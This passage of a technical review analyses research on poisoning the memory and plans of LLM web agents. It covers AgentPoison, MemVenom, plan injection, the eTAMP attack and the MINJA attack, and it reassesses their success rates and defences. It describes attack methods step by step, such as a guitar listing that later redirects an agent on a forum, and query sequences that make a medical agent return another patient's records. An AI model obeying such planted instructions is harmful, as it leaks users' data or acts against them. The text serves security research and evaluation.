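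Even the 62.6% may overstate the effect of the planted records. In one experiment on the health-records agent with Llama 3, all the retrieved records were poisoned in 96.7% of tests. The agent produced the target action in 7.7% of those tests, or 7.4% of all tests. Even if it also did so in every one of the remaining 3.3%, the total would be only 10.7%. Yet 68.9% of tests counted as end-to-end successes. Most of these must have happened without the target action, perhaps through ordinary errors, since this agent gave correct results only 34.4% of the time without the trigger. The study doesn't report how often the same outcomes occurred with a clean memory.

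### What happened when memory systems rewrote the text

AgentPoison assumes that the memory contains exactly what the attacker wrote. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen, Yang et al., 2026) tested the attack without that assumption, adapting it so that the text had to enter memory through a conversation. The test used three agents, each with 2,000 harmless records and one poisoning attempt. The table shows how often an agent's response followed the planted text when the request contained the trigger.

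| Memory system | Personal agent | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 72% | 51% | 43% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| LangMem | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The last three systems have a language model extract or rewrite information before storage. The model may drop the trigger as noise, paraphrase it, or save the trigger and the harmful content as separate records. The attack can also fail after both parts are stored. With LangMem, the medical agent's memory contained both after 79% of attempts, but the search never ranked the poisoned record first.

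This was a hard test for AgentPoison, because Chen, Xiang and colleagues had planted 2 to 20 records per agent in their main experiments. Rewriting does not reliably protect an agent. An attack that Wang, Chen and colleagues designed for these three systems succeeded 77% to 95% of the time.

Newer benchmarks also require the attacker's text to enter memory by normal means. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures the write and retrieval phases separately, and the attacker in *MemSecBench* (2026) cannot directly access the memory system's private storage.

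### Plan injection against Agent-E

In June 2025, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues tested two web agents, Browser-use and Agent-E, by editing their stored context. Browser-use has a single controller that chooses each step based on the user's goal and a record of what it has done so far. Agent-E has a planner that divides the task into subtasks and a separate component that carries out the subtasks in the browser. After every step, the planner compares progress with the plan and adjusts the plan if necessary.

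Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues inserted extra steps into Agent-E's current plan, an attack they call plan injection. Agent-E keeps nothing between sessions, so it has no stored history to poison. In earlier work, the same researchers had changed the stored history of the financial agent ElizaOS. Plan injection applies the same idea within a single task, so it doesn't test whether an attack persists.

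They compared three ways of writing the extra step. Suppose the user wants a recipe:

- An unrelated injection tells the agent to send the user's address to some website.
- A task-aligned injection fits the subject, for example by recommending a particular grocery app for the ingredients.
- A chained injection leads from the task to the attack in plausible stages. The agent should find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is closest, and then send the address to the attacker's site.

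The first benchmark has 15 examples in each of four categories, and Agent-E attempted each example five times. Agent-E used GPT-4o to plan and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to operate the browser.

Answers to opinion questions were the easiest to manipulate. Agent-E gave the planted opinion in 94.7% of runs with task-aligned injections and 70.7% with unrelated ones, and in at least one case it named a pop song as the most influential tech product. On factual questions, such as which country has the largest population, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. Task-aligned advertisements succeeded in 78.7% of runs. The difference between opinions and facts would be too large to attribute to chance even if the five attempts at each example always ended the same way, which would leave only 15 independent results per category.

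Facts were probably harder to change because the agent can find evidence against a false claim. It has no comparable evidence to check when asked for the most influential product. Shopping recommendations are also partly matters of opinion, so they may be vulnerable in the same way, although this benchmark didn't test that.

Attempts to steal private data succeeded in 0% of runs with unrelated injections, 35.6% with task-aligned injections and 53.3% with chained injections. This order is plausible, but the difference between task-aligned and chained injections is uncertain. The design implies 75 runs, but no whole number of successes in 75 runs gives 35.6%, while 16 successes in 45 runs does. If both rates come from 45 runs, the 17.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points.

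Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues attribute the gain to the meaning of the injected text. The embeddings of chained injections were close to both the user's task and the attacker's goal, while those of unrelated injections were far from the task. They compared embeddings on nine tasks, the first fifth of their other benchmark, and didn't vary similarity separately from the chain of reasons. A step that gives the planner a reason to look up the address might work just as well with less similar wording.

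### Defences that covered the web page but not the plan

The second benchmark compares plan injection with ordinary prompt injection. It uses 45 tasks from WebVoyager, a test set that runs on live public websites, with five tasks from each of nine domains. In one task, the user wants the most popular open-source project on a given subject. The attacker always wants the user's name, date of birth and address. A language model wrote each injection during the run, based on the agent's output so far.

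Without defences, both types of attack succeeded against both agents more than 80% of the time. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues then added two defences. The sandwich defence puts tags around text from web pages and tells the model that anything between them is data, not instructions. The secure prompt adds general warnings about tool misuse to the system instruction.

These defences greatly reduced prompt injection on Agent-E, even when the hostile text appeared in every page the agent retrieved, but a single chained injection into the plan still succeeded 46% of the time. On Browser-use, which has no separate plan, the equivalent injection into memory succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 31% for task-aligned text and 19% for unrelated text.

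The sandwich defence couldn't have stopped these attacks, because its tags mark text from web pages and the attacker's text was in the plan. Tagging the plan as data wouldn't help either, since the agent is supposed to follow its plan. The experiment shows that protecting one input doesn't protect another. Because the defences treated memory and web pages differently, it doesn't show that the same text is inherently more persuasive in memory than on a page.

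Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues call their attack the weakest form of context manipulation because the attacker can't alter the user's request, the web pages or the system instruction. Although the change is small, making it requires privileged access to the agent's stored plan, which is usually much harder to get than the ability to publish a web page.

The paper also concludes that Agent-E's separate planner offers some protection. But the 17-point gap between the agents on chained injections is within the margin of error, which is about 20 points for 45 tasks. The attacks also differed, altering a plan in one agent and a history in the other. The clearest evidence for a benefit is that Agent-E never leaked private data after an unrelated injection in the first benchmark, although those were different tasks.

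In one version of the abstract, plan injection is up to three times as successful as prompt injection. In the conference's version, injections that fit the task are up to three times as successful as injections that don't, which agrees with the 63% and 19% on Browser-use.

All these rates come from GPT-4o, which was already a year old in June 2025. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues mention early signs that models with stronger reasoning are harder to attack, but they didn't test this systematically.

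### MemVenom and memories made of images

Many web agents work from screenshots and may store images as well as text. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on memory that stores both and links its records in a graph. The attacker plants three connected parts. One makes the agent retrieve the records, one contains the attacker's goal, and one encourages the agent to put the recalled memory ahead of the user's request.

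1. Before the agent goes into use, the attacker adds the linked records to its memory.
2. The user asks for a list of graduate internships, and the agent opens a page that contains a small visual mark, the trigger.
3. The program searches memory with a screenshot of the page. The mark moves the screenshot's vector close to that of a planted image, so the program retrieves the planted record.
4. The links bring the attacker's goal and the third part into the model's input. The third part is an image with faint text and slight pixel changes, both meant to make the model give priority to memory.
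5. The agent opens the attacker's page instead of looking for internships.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues found the mark much as Chen, Xiang and colleagues found their trigger words. Screenshots with the mark should have vectors close to each other and far from those of ordinary screenshots and existing records. The attacker can change the goal by replacing only the part that states it.

They tested the attack on three web agents: SeeAct, LiteWebAgent and a ReAct-style agent, which alternates reasoning and actions. Each agent ran with four models that accept images. The users' tasks came from the set released with SeeAct and required real public websites, but the harmful actions took place on local test pages with a fake bank, fake files and invented private data. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 both retrieved a planted record and carried out the attacker's goal.

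| Attacker's goal | SeeAct | LiteWebAgent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a decoy page | 80.0% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Transfer money | 28.6% | 75.2% | 34.8% |
| Send private data | 92.7% | 94.4% | 22.5% |
| Delete a file | 87.8% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

The headline figure of 99.15% is for the decoy page with the ReAct agent. The lowest rate in the study, 22.52%, comes from the same model and agent with a different goal. The average across all 48 combinations of model, agent and goal is about 72%.

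The peak rate probably also comes from few tasks. After retrieving the decoy record, GPT-5.4 followed it in 88.24%, 94.12% and 100% of cases on the three agents, which match 15, 16 and 17 out of 17. If the 100% is 17 of 17 tasks, the true rate could still be as low as about 80%.

Retrieval succeeded more than 90% of the time in all but one of the 48 combinations, so most of the variation in the attack's success comes from whether the agent obeyed. For the decoy page on SeeAct with Qwen3-VL-8B, a planted record with only text succeeded 73.6% of the time. Adding faint text in an image raised this to 84.9%, and adding the pixel changes raised it to 94.0%. Without the part that triggers retrieval, the rate was zero. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from retrieving a plain written instruction at the right moment, and the image adds about 20 percentage points.

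Two simple defences were partly effective. A fixed set of safety rules lowered the attack success rate from 94.0% to 77.7% on SeeAct and from 80.2% to 76.0% on the ReAct agent. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, lowered it to 75.9% on SeeAct and 50.7% on the ReAct agent.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also conclude that the poisoned memory mostly leaves normal tasks unaffected. The reported percentages are again consistent with 17 tasks per condition. SeeAct completed two or three of them with a clean memory, and after poisoning, each agent completed between two fewer and three more tasks than before. A test this small could easily miss moderate harm to normal performance.

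### Is MemVenom a black-box attack?

In a black-box attack, the attacker can use a system but can't see inside it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker has no access to the language model's weights or the memory system's internal scores, and can't change the agent's instructions. They used substitute models to build the image that favours memory, so the label is fair for the language model.

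The attacker can add text, images and links to the agent's memory before the agent goes into use. To find the visual mark, the attacker uses the same image encoder as the retrieval system and measures distances from the records already in memory. A mark made for one encoder also worked to some degree with others, so an attacker might not need the exact encoder, but would still need write access to the memory.

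The mark also has to appear on a page that the agent visits later. In the experiments, the researchers added it at a fixed position in the screenshot. A real attacker would have to get it onto the page, and someone who can do that could often put a hostile instruction there directly. But if the attacker also poisons the agent's memory, the page needs only a small mark with no readable instruction, which a filter for suspicious text might miss.

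### Why the success rates can't be ranked

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What else the test supplies | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 2 to 20 records | Trigger in the user's request | 81.2%: all retrieved records are poisoned |
| Plan injection, opinions | Current plan | Nothing | 94.7%: agent gives the planted opinion |
| Plan injection, WebVoyager | Current plan | Defences against prompt injection | 46%: attack on private data succeeds |
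| MemVenom, decoy page | Linked text and images | Mark on the current page | 99.15%: record retrieved and decoy page opened |

These rates do not show that MemVenom is twice as dangerous as plan injection. The experiments used different models, agents and defences, and opening a decoy page is easier than finding someone's address and sending it to a stranger. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, similarly declines to compare AgentPoison's rate with results from tests of false facts, because a hidden trigger and a false fact are different attacks.

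Even a single experiment can produce very different rates, any of which could appear in an abstract as the success rate. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed a hostile instruction in a tool's output and followed it through a series of later tasks. When the agent used A-Mem, it retrieved the instruction in 89.8% of the later tasks and carried it out in 21.0% of them. It carried out the instruction at least once in 45.7% of the task series.

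Zhang, Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running MemVenom and a version of AgentPoison that they adapted to images on the same agents and tasks. On SeeAct with Qwen3-VL-8B, MemVenom succeeded 94.0% of the time and the adapted AgentPoison 74.3%. With the larger Qwen3-VL-Plus, the rates were 89.3% and 85.1%, so changing only the model cut MemVenom's lead from 19.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

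## Experiments in which a web page poisons the agent's memory

Zou and colleagues designed the eTAMP attack, published in April 2026, for an attacker who can only post text on a website, as any seller or forum member can. This attacker cannot write directly into the agent's memory or plan, as the researchers did in the previous section's attacks. Instead, the agent reads the hostile text during one task (task A), the program stores the run in the agent's memory, and the text takes effect during a later task on a different site (task B).

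### From a guitar listing to a forum

One of their examples starts in a shop and ends on a forum.

1. A seller adds a short passage to the description of a red guitar.
2. A user asks the agent to buy a red guitar. The agent opens the listing, so the passage enters its input. The passage only applies on the forum, so the agent buys the guitar as usual.
3. The program stores the whole run, including the text of the listing.
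4. Later, the user asks the agent to look for reviews of the guitar on the forum. The program retrieves the stored purchase because it concerns the same guitar, and inserts it as earlier turns of the conversation.
5. The agent is now on the forum, so the passage applies. If the agent obeys, it opens an address that the seller has chosen.

The attacker may know which kinds of site agents visit and which actions they can take, but not what the user will ask for, when, or what else is in memory. Zou and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

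$$\max_x \Pr\left[g \in \tau_B(m_A)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Eval}(\tau_A(x)) = \mathrm{Eval}(\tau_A)$$

where $x$ is the planted text, $g$ the action the attacker wants, $m_A$ the stored record of task A and $\tau_B(m_A)$ the agent's run of task B with that record. The constraint means that task A has to end the same way with the planted text as without it.

The text consists of some emphasis, a condition and a goal. The condition always includes the agent being on the target site. On the forum, the goal is to open an address that contains a glowing review and a five-star rating. On a shop or classifieds site, the goal is to open an address meant to take the attacker's product to the checkout. An attack counts as successful if the agent gives the command to open the address, even if no review or order results.

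Zou and colleagues tested three versions of the text. Baseline injection uses familiar prompt-injection phrases, and its condition is met whenever the agent is on the target site. Authority framing imitates a system message and presents the address as a necessary step to recover from an error. The condition for frustration exploitation is met only when the agent is on the target site and having trouble with it, for example because its clicks do nothing.

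### How the researchers paired the tasks

The experiment used about 280 pairs of tasks from WebArena and VisualWebArena, each linking two different sites. To find the pairs, Zou and colleagues first ran all the tasks without an attack and listed the items that the agent came across, such as products and posts. They then compared these items with the instructions for other tasks. If $I_A$ is the set of items from task A, $v_i$ the embedding of an item's name and $v_B$ the embedding of task B's instruction, the similarity of the two tasks is

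$$s(A,B) = \max_{i \in I_A} \cos(v_i, v_B)$$

For each task B, they chose the tasks A with the highest scores. They reasoned that a real memory system would retrieve the records of those tasks anyway, so they gave the agent the paired record directly instead of building such a system. In the main experiments, they also skipped the poisoned run of task A. They took the record of a clean run and added the hostile text to the page where the agent would have read it.

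Six models took part: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and three models from the Qwen family (Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B).

In some runs, the researchers deliberately made the website malfunction during task B. They call this condition Chaos Monkey, after a Netflix tool that shuts down servers at random to test whether a service keeps working. Some clicks had no effect, scrolling went the wrong way, and typed text came out garbled. For example, "Place for Karaoke lovers" became "Qmbdf gps Lbsbplf mpwfst", with each letter shifted one place along the alphabet.

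### Attack success rates

The table shows how often the attack succeeded in task B when the websites worked normally.

| Model | Baseline injection | Authority framing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The frustration text had little effect on working sites, succeeding in 3.6% of runs with GPT-5-mini, 5.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B and 2.1% with Qwen3.5-122B. On malfunctioning sites, it succeeded in 32.5% of runs with GPT-5-mini and 23.4% with GPT-5.2. With 280 pairs, the margin of error is about 5.5 points for the 32.5% rate and about 2 points for the 3.6% rate, so sampling error can't explain the rise for GPT-5-mini.

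In the eTAMP experiments, authority framing made a large difference only for GPT-5.2. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) compared several wordings of the same hostile instruction on GPT-4o-mini, within a single session. A plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 scenarios, an appeal to authority in 12 and an instruction to take on a new role in 15. None of the other wordings differed significantly from the appeal to authority (p = 0.054 for the plain request). Wording probably matters, but the eTAMP results suggest that the most effective wording varies by model.

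The results also depended on which site came first.

| Model and text | Forum to classifieds | Forum to shop | Shop to forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, frustration, with faults | 13.1% | 26.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2, frustration, with faults | 32.1% | 31.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2, authority, no faults | 42.9% | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, baseline, no faults | 2.4% | 11.8% | 40.0% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that attacks from the shop to the forum worked best on some models because posting a review seems less serious than buying something. That explanation fits the results for GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.2 was much more likely to open the purchase address than the review address when the sites malfunctioned. The attack directions also differ in their tasks and in how the researchers chose the attacker's product, so the type of harm may not explain the difference.

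The text almost never took effect too early, during task A. In runs where the agent itself carried out task A, it opened the attacker's address once in 283 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and authority framing, and twice in 282 with Qwen3-VL-32B and baseline injection. It never did so with the other eight combinations of model and text. The agent's behaviour in task A would therefore rarely alert the user, although someone who read the listing might still notice the text.

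### Why faults raised the attack rate

Zou and colleagues interpret the rise from 3.6% to 32.5% as a sign that frustrated agents are more willing to follow questionable instructions. However, the frustration text applies only when the agent is having trouble, and the faults create the trouble it describes. An agent that took the text literally would ignore it on a working site and obey it on a broken one, without becoming any more willing to follow instructions. The attack almost never triggered early, which is consistent with this explanation. For example, GPT-OSS-120B obeyed the baseline text in 13.5% of complete runs during task B but never during task A, when the text's condition was false.

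The agents also had more steps in the runs with faults, where the researchers raised the limit from 15 to 37 and the average run grew from 7.7 steps to 17.7. Dividing the attack rates by these averages gives about 0.47% per step without faults and 1.8% with them, about a fourfold rise, compared with a ninefold rise in the overall rate. If the agent had been as likely to obey at each step as it was in runs without faults, 17.7 steps would have produced an attack rate of about 8%, so longer runs explain a small part of the increase.

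The condition being true doesn't fully explain the rest. The condition in the baseline text was true in practically every run of task B, yet GPT-5-mini obeyed the text only 4.6% of the time. Even scaled to 17.7 steps, that rate would be only about 10%. Something else about the frustration text on a broken site must have made it more effective. The agent may be more suggestible when its actions fail, as Zou and colleagues believe. Or the text may seem more relevant because it offers a way out of a problem the agent has. The two texts also differ in other wording.

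For GPT-5-mini, the experiment covers three of the four combinations needed to separate these possibilities.

| Condition in the text | Working site, 15 steps | Faulty site, 37 steps |
|---|---|---|
| On the target site | 4.6% | Not tested |
| On the target site and having trouble | 3.6% | 32.5% |

The experiment lacks a control that places the baseline text on the faulty site. A result near 10% would mean that faults don't make the agent more obedient in general, apart from any effect of giving it more time, while a result near 30% would support the frustration hypothesis. A sample of 280 pairs would easily be large enough to distinguish these results.

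Another useful control would keep the site working, show a harmless notice in half of the runs, and use an attack text that applies only when the notice is visible. This would measure how much the attack rate rises simply because a condition becomes true.

Researchers could remove the effect of the step limit by giving all runs 37 steps. They could also do so without new runs, by counting only the attacks in the first 15 steps of the runs with faults. Raising the limit alone may change little. Rashidi allowed the same agent three, five or seven turns, and an instruction in the first tool's output succeeded in 60%, 60% and 65% of scenarios. But most of those tasks ended within three steps, so the agent rarely needed the extra turns, whereas the faults in eTAMP kept the agent working for longer.

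*SSCBench* and a study of phone agents show how such tests could be more informative. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though the agent had different information in each. In eTAMP, logging when the agent first saw a failed click or garbled text would show whether it obeyed only after noticing the problem. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) also silently drops some of the agents' actions, but its agents have no poisoned memory, so its results can't fill the empty cell in the table.

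Zou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether three of the models explicitly recognised that the site was malfunctioning. GPT-5.2 did so most often and completed more tasks than the others despite the faults. The researchers connect this awareness with GPT-5.2's vulnerability to the attack, but when the site had faults, GPT-5.2 obeyed the attack less often than GPT-5-mini (23.4% compared with 32.5%). Three models are also too few to establish a correlation. Awareness could matter for a simpler reason, since an agent has to notice the faults to know that the attack's condition is true.

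Whatever the cause, the 32.5% applies only when the second website malfunctions, and an attacker who can only post text can't arrange that. If 5% of visits had comparable faults, GPT-5-mini's overall rate would be

$$0.95 \times 3.6\% + 0.05 \times 32.5\% \approx 5.0\%$$

The 22.3% for GPT-5.2 with authority framing is more worrying in practice because it doesn't require any faults.

### Are more capable models less secure?

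Zou and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are not more secure, mainly because GPT-5.2 was vulnerable despite completing more tasks than most of the others. Capability doesn't guarantee security, but a model can be as capable as GPT-5.2 and much harder to attack with the authority text. Qwen3.5-122B completed about as many tasks as GPT-5.2 when there was no attack, yet it obeyed the authority text in none of 283 pairs, compared with 63 of 282 for GPT-5.2. The true rate for Qwen3.5-122B is therefore unlikely to be above about 1.1%.

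The models' ranking by how often they follow injected instructions also depends on how the injection is worded. GPT-5.2 followed them less often than GPT-5-mini with baseline injection, but much more often with authority framing. Results from a single attack therefore can't establish which model is more secure, let alone how security relates to capability in general.

Other experiments don't show that stronger models are easier to attack either. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests prompt injection within one session on six models. The attack success rate ranged from 13% of tasks with GPT-5 to 43% with DeepSeek-R1.

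A low attack success rate can also mean that the model never received the hostile text. Rashidi's tests included 20 scenarios with a hostile instruction in the first tool's output. GPT-4o-mini carried out the attack in 12 of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. But Haiku called no tools in 9 of the scenarios, so it never received the instruction. In the other 11, it received the instruction and ignored it.

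Zou and colleagues checked for this problem with a recall test. They gave each model the complete history, including the authority text, described the pattern of the text, and asked for the attacker's address.

| Model | Found the text | Obeyed it in task B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 14.5% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-120B's apparent immunity comes largely from its inability to find information in a long history, but the model wasn't immune. It obeyed the text in about 41 of 282 runs and found it in only 19 recall tests, so it must have been able to read the text in many cases where it failed the recall test. One likely reason for these failures is that it sometimes returned an empty response, which Zou and colleagues mention as a possible cause. The recall test is more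 informative for Qwen3-VL-32B, which always found the text and still rarely obeyed it. Qwen3.5-122B wasn't given the recall test, so its low attack rate could mean either that it resisted the text or that it overlooked it.

### Storage and retrieval in a complete attack

The main eTAMP experiments assumed that storage and retrieval always succeed ($P(W) = P(R \mid W) = 1$ in the notation of the previous section).

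In a further set of runs without faults, Zou and colleagues had the agent carry out task A itself. The agent didn't always visit the poisoned page, so the hostile text entered the stored record in only 58.5% to 77.7% of runs.

| Model and text | Attack success with a supplied record | Attack success when stored | Text stored | Attack success, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, baseline | 19.5% | 17.9% | 75.2% | 13.5% |
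| GPT-OSS-120B, authority | 14.5% | 10.5% | 70.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, baseline | 4.6% | 6.1% | 75.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, authority | 2.5% | 4.1% | 61.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, frustration | 5.3% | 4.2% | 58.5% | 2.5% |

When the text was in the record, the attack succeeded about as often as it did with a record the researchers supplied. This supports their shortcut of supplying the record and shows that a web page alone can poison an agent's memory. But they didn't run the complete attack with GPT-5.2 or with faults, so they didn't test it under the conditions that produced the study's three highest rates (32.5%, 23.4% and 22.3%). If GPT-5-mini stored the text as often as it did in the complete runs, its 32.5% rate would fall to between 20% and 25%.

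Even the complete runs supplied the right record for task B, so the study never measured retrieval. How often a real agent would retrieve the record depends on its design. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* compares Hermes, which loads its memory at the start of every session, with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, which searches its memory only when the model decides to. A poisoned record is more likely to reach the model in Hermes. For GPT-5.2 with authority framing, 70% storage and 50% retrieval would reduce the attack rate from 22.3% to about 8%. (Both percentages are invented for illustration.)

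The pairing of tasks also favoured the attacker. The researchers chose each task A because it resembled a known task B, and in attacks from the forum to another site, they promoted a product the agent would encounter there. A real attacker would have to guess both task B and the product. An attacker might make up for this by posting on many pages, but the experiment used one poisoned record at a time.

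These rates may also differ in deployed agents. The tested agents completed at most 17.6% of the tasks, so the results may not carry over to agents that finish most tasks quickly. The tested agents also used only raw trajectory memory, which stores whole runs, so eTAMP needs no instruction to make the agent keep the false content. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes some attacks through web content that do need such an instruction. The next section covers poisoning of consolidated memory, where a model decides what to keep.

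The study also did not test the "forever" in its title, since each pair has only one later task. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the attacker again only publishes outside content, and the agent writes the malicious rule into its own memory. The researchers then had the agent answer questions about up to five harmless sources before testing whether it followed the rule. The attack rate was still high after five sources in several settings, and it showed no general decline. This suggests a poisoned record can survive some ordinary use, though the setup differs too much from eTAMP's to count as a replication.

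No one appears to have published an independent replication of eTAMP as of early December 2026. The closest later experiment with web agents is MemVenom, but Zhang and colleagues inserted the poisoned records directly into the agent's memory.

### Site permissions

Zou and colleagues argue that eTAMP gets around rules that let an agent act only on the sites its current task requires, because the text takes effect only after the user sends the agent to the second site. In the guitar example, the attacker's address is also on the forum, so the agent is allowed to open it at that point.

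The argument holds for a rule that checks nothing except the site. But the experiment included no permission system, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would get past one, and products may have other safeguards. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes several in Google's browser:

- For each session, Chrome keeps a list of sites on which the agent may act. The full design also has a list of sites that it may only read.
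- A separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so the hostile text can't influence it directly.
- A fixed rule restricts addresses that the model has written itself to known, public ones.
- The agent is supposed to ask the user before a purchase or a message.

The site list wouldn't stop the guitar attack, because the forum would be on the list. The separate model might stop it, since opening an address that submits a review doesn't help the user find reviews. The rule about addresses might also block it, because an address containing a made-up review is unlikely to be publicly known. A request for confirmation could stop an unwanted purchase. Nobody has tested these safeguards against eTAMP.

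The closest thing to a defence in the eTAMP study was a reminder of the user's task in every observation instead of only the first. Under authority framing, GPT-5.2 followed the attacker's instructions in 25.2% of runs with the reminder and 22.3% without it, so the reminder didn't help.

Site boundaries are weak protection even when memory is not involved. *Prismata* (2026) notes that a shop's own buttons, customers' reviews and outside advertisements all appear on the same page, so trusting the site means trusting text from strangers. *SPIDES* (2026) gives the example of a private message on a social network that tells the agent to copy the user's recovery e-mail address into their public profile, which would expose the address without it leaving the site. A strict boundary would also interrupt harmless tasks that may require the agent to carry a product name from one site to another.

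Hostile text on one site can also affect another site within a single session. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), the user wants a summary of a page about a billing export. A note on the page claims that the work can't continue until someone clears an access review, and a link leads to a consent page on a different service. The attacker wants the agent to approve access that the user never mentioned. An attack can cross between sites without memory, but memory lets the attacker wait until the user visits the second site.

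Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured the reverse problem, in which data from the agent's history leaks to a web page. A browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading data on another. An agent can break this separation because its history contains what it read on earlier sites. In their tests, the agent handled private data on one site and then visited a second site whose text included a hostile request for that data. With GPT-5.4 in the open-source browser BrowserOS, the agent wrote the data into the second site in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. Without the hostile request, this didn't happen when the agent visited the sites one after the other.

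Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. They carried out a complete data theft on ChatGPT Atlas. They also found that some browsers met the preconditions for poisoning the agent's chat memory and for forging a user's actions on another site, but they did not demonstrate either attack.

To prevent such leaks, Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which labels data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it into a different site. It stopped every leak in their tests. In principle, the same labels could mark the guitar seller's passage as text from the shop when the agent is on the forum. To stop eTAMP, the label would have to stay with the record in long-term storage. The browser would also have to treat opening an address as writing, because the agent in eTAMP doesn't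 type anything into the forum.

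## Experiments with poison that arrives through queries, e-mails and documents

In the eTAMP experiments, the program saved each run word for word, so the planted text entered memory whenever the agent read the page. Many assistants use consolidated memory, in which a model selects what to keep. An attacker who can only ask the agent questions, send an e-mail or share a document must write text that the model will keep. The main experiments on such attacks use simulated offices, shops and medical databases rather than WebArena.

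### Write rates and use rates

An attack on consolidated memory can fail because the agent doesn't save the attacker's content or because it never acts on what it saved, so experiments need to measure two rates. The write rate $w$ is the share of attempts after which memory contains the attacker's content, written $P(W)$ in the earlier notation. The use rate $u$, which combines retrieval and action, is the share of successful writes that change what the agent does in a later task. The end-to-end success rate is $w \times u$.

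*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, by Dash, Ge and colleagues, measures how often the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes save an attacker's content and how often they later act on it. In one attack, a document contains an instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes". OpenClaw saved the attacker's content in 67.9% of tests and later acted on 13.8% of what it had saved, so the attack succeeded in 9.4% of all tests. When the document contained a plain command to save something, OpenClaw saved the content in only 18.3% of tests but acted on 44.2% of those records, for an overall success rate of 8.1%. OpenClaw therefore saved content from the first attack nearly four times as often, but the two attacks succeeded at similar rates.

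Dash and colleagues call the write rate the "attack success rate", a term that most other studies use for the final outcome.

### MINJA: poisoning memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack carried out by an ordinary user of the agent. It works on agents that store each question with the reasoning that answered it and retrieve similar questions as examples. For instance, an attacker might want an agent that looks up medical records to return patient B's data when asked about patient A.

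1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a few sentences claiming that A's data is now in B's record.
2. The agent's reasoning begins by stating that A's data is under B, and the agent looks up B. The program stores the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent retrieves its own earlier reasoning as an example and reaches the same conclusion.
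4. The attacker repeats this until the question contains no explanation at all. Memory now holds a normal question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B.
5. Another user asks for A's prescriptions. The program retrieves the stored question because it is so similar, and the agent returns B's prescriptions.

The agent produces the bad reasoning itself, without the attacker writing it directly. It then copies its own reasoning, much as in the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues observed.

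Dong and colleagues tested nine swaps for each combination of agent, data and model.

| Agent and swap | Model | Attack queries that produced the bad reasoning | Later queries that it misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, drugs | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Simulated shop, products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Simulated shop, products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
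| Exam questions, answers | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, answers | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Average | | 98.2% | 76.8% |

The 76.8% is already an end-to-end rate, because Dong and colleagues measured it after sending all the attack queries, including those that had failed. Multiplying it by the other average would therefore be wrong. The rate applies to a campaign of 10 or 15 attack queries per swap, each repeated in several shortened versions.

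The attack was large compared with the memory. The medical agent stores every run, so 15 attack queries and their shortened versions could leave 75 or more bad records, while other users asked only 50 questions. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% with swapped patients but stayed above 80% with swapped drugs and products. These tests don't show how well the attack would work on a hospital's system, which might hold thousands of ordinary records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) re-tests memory injection in combination with defences that score how far to trust each record.

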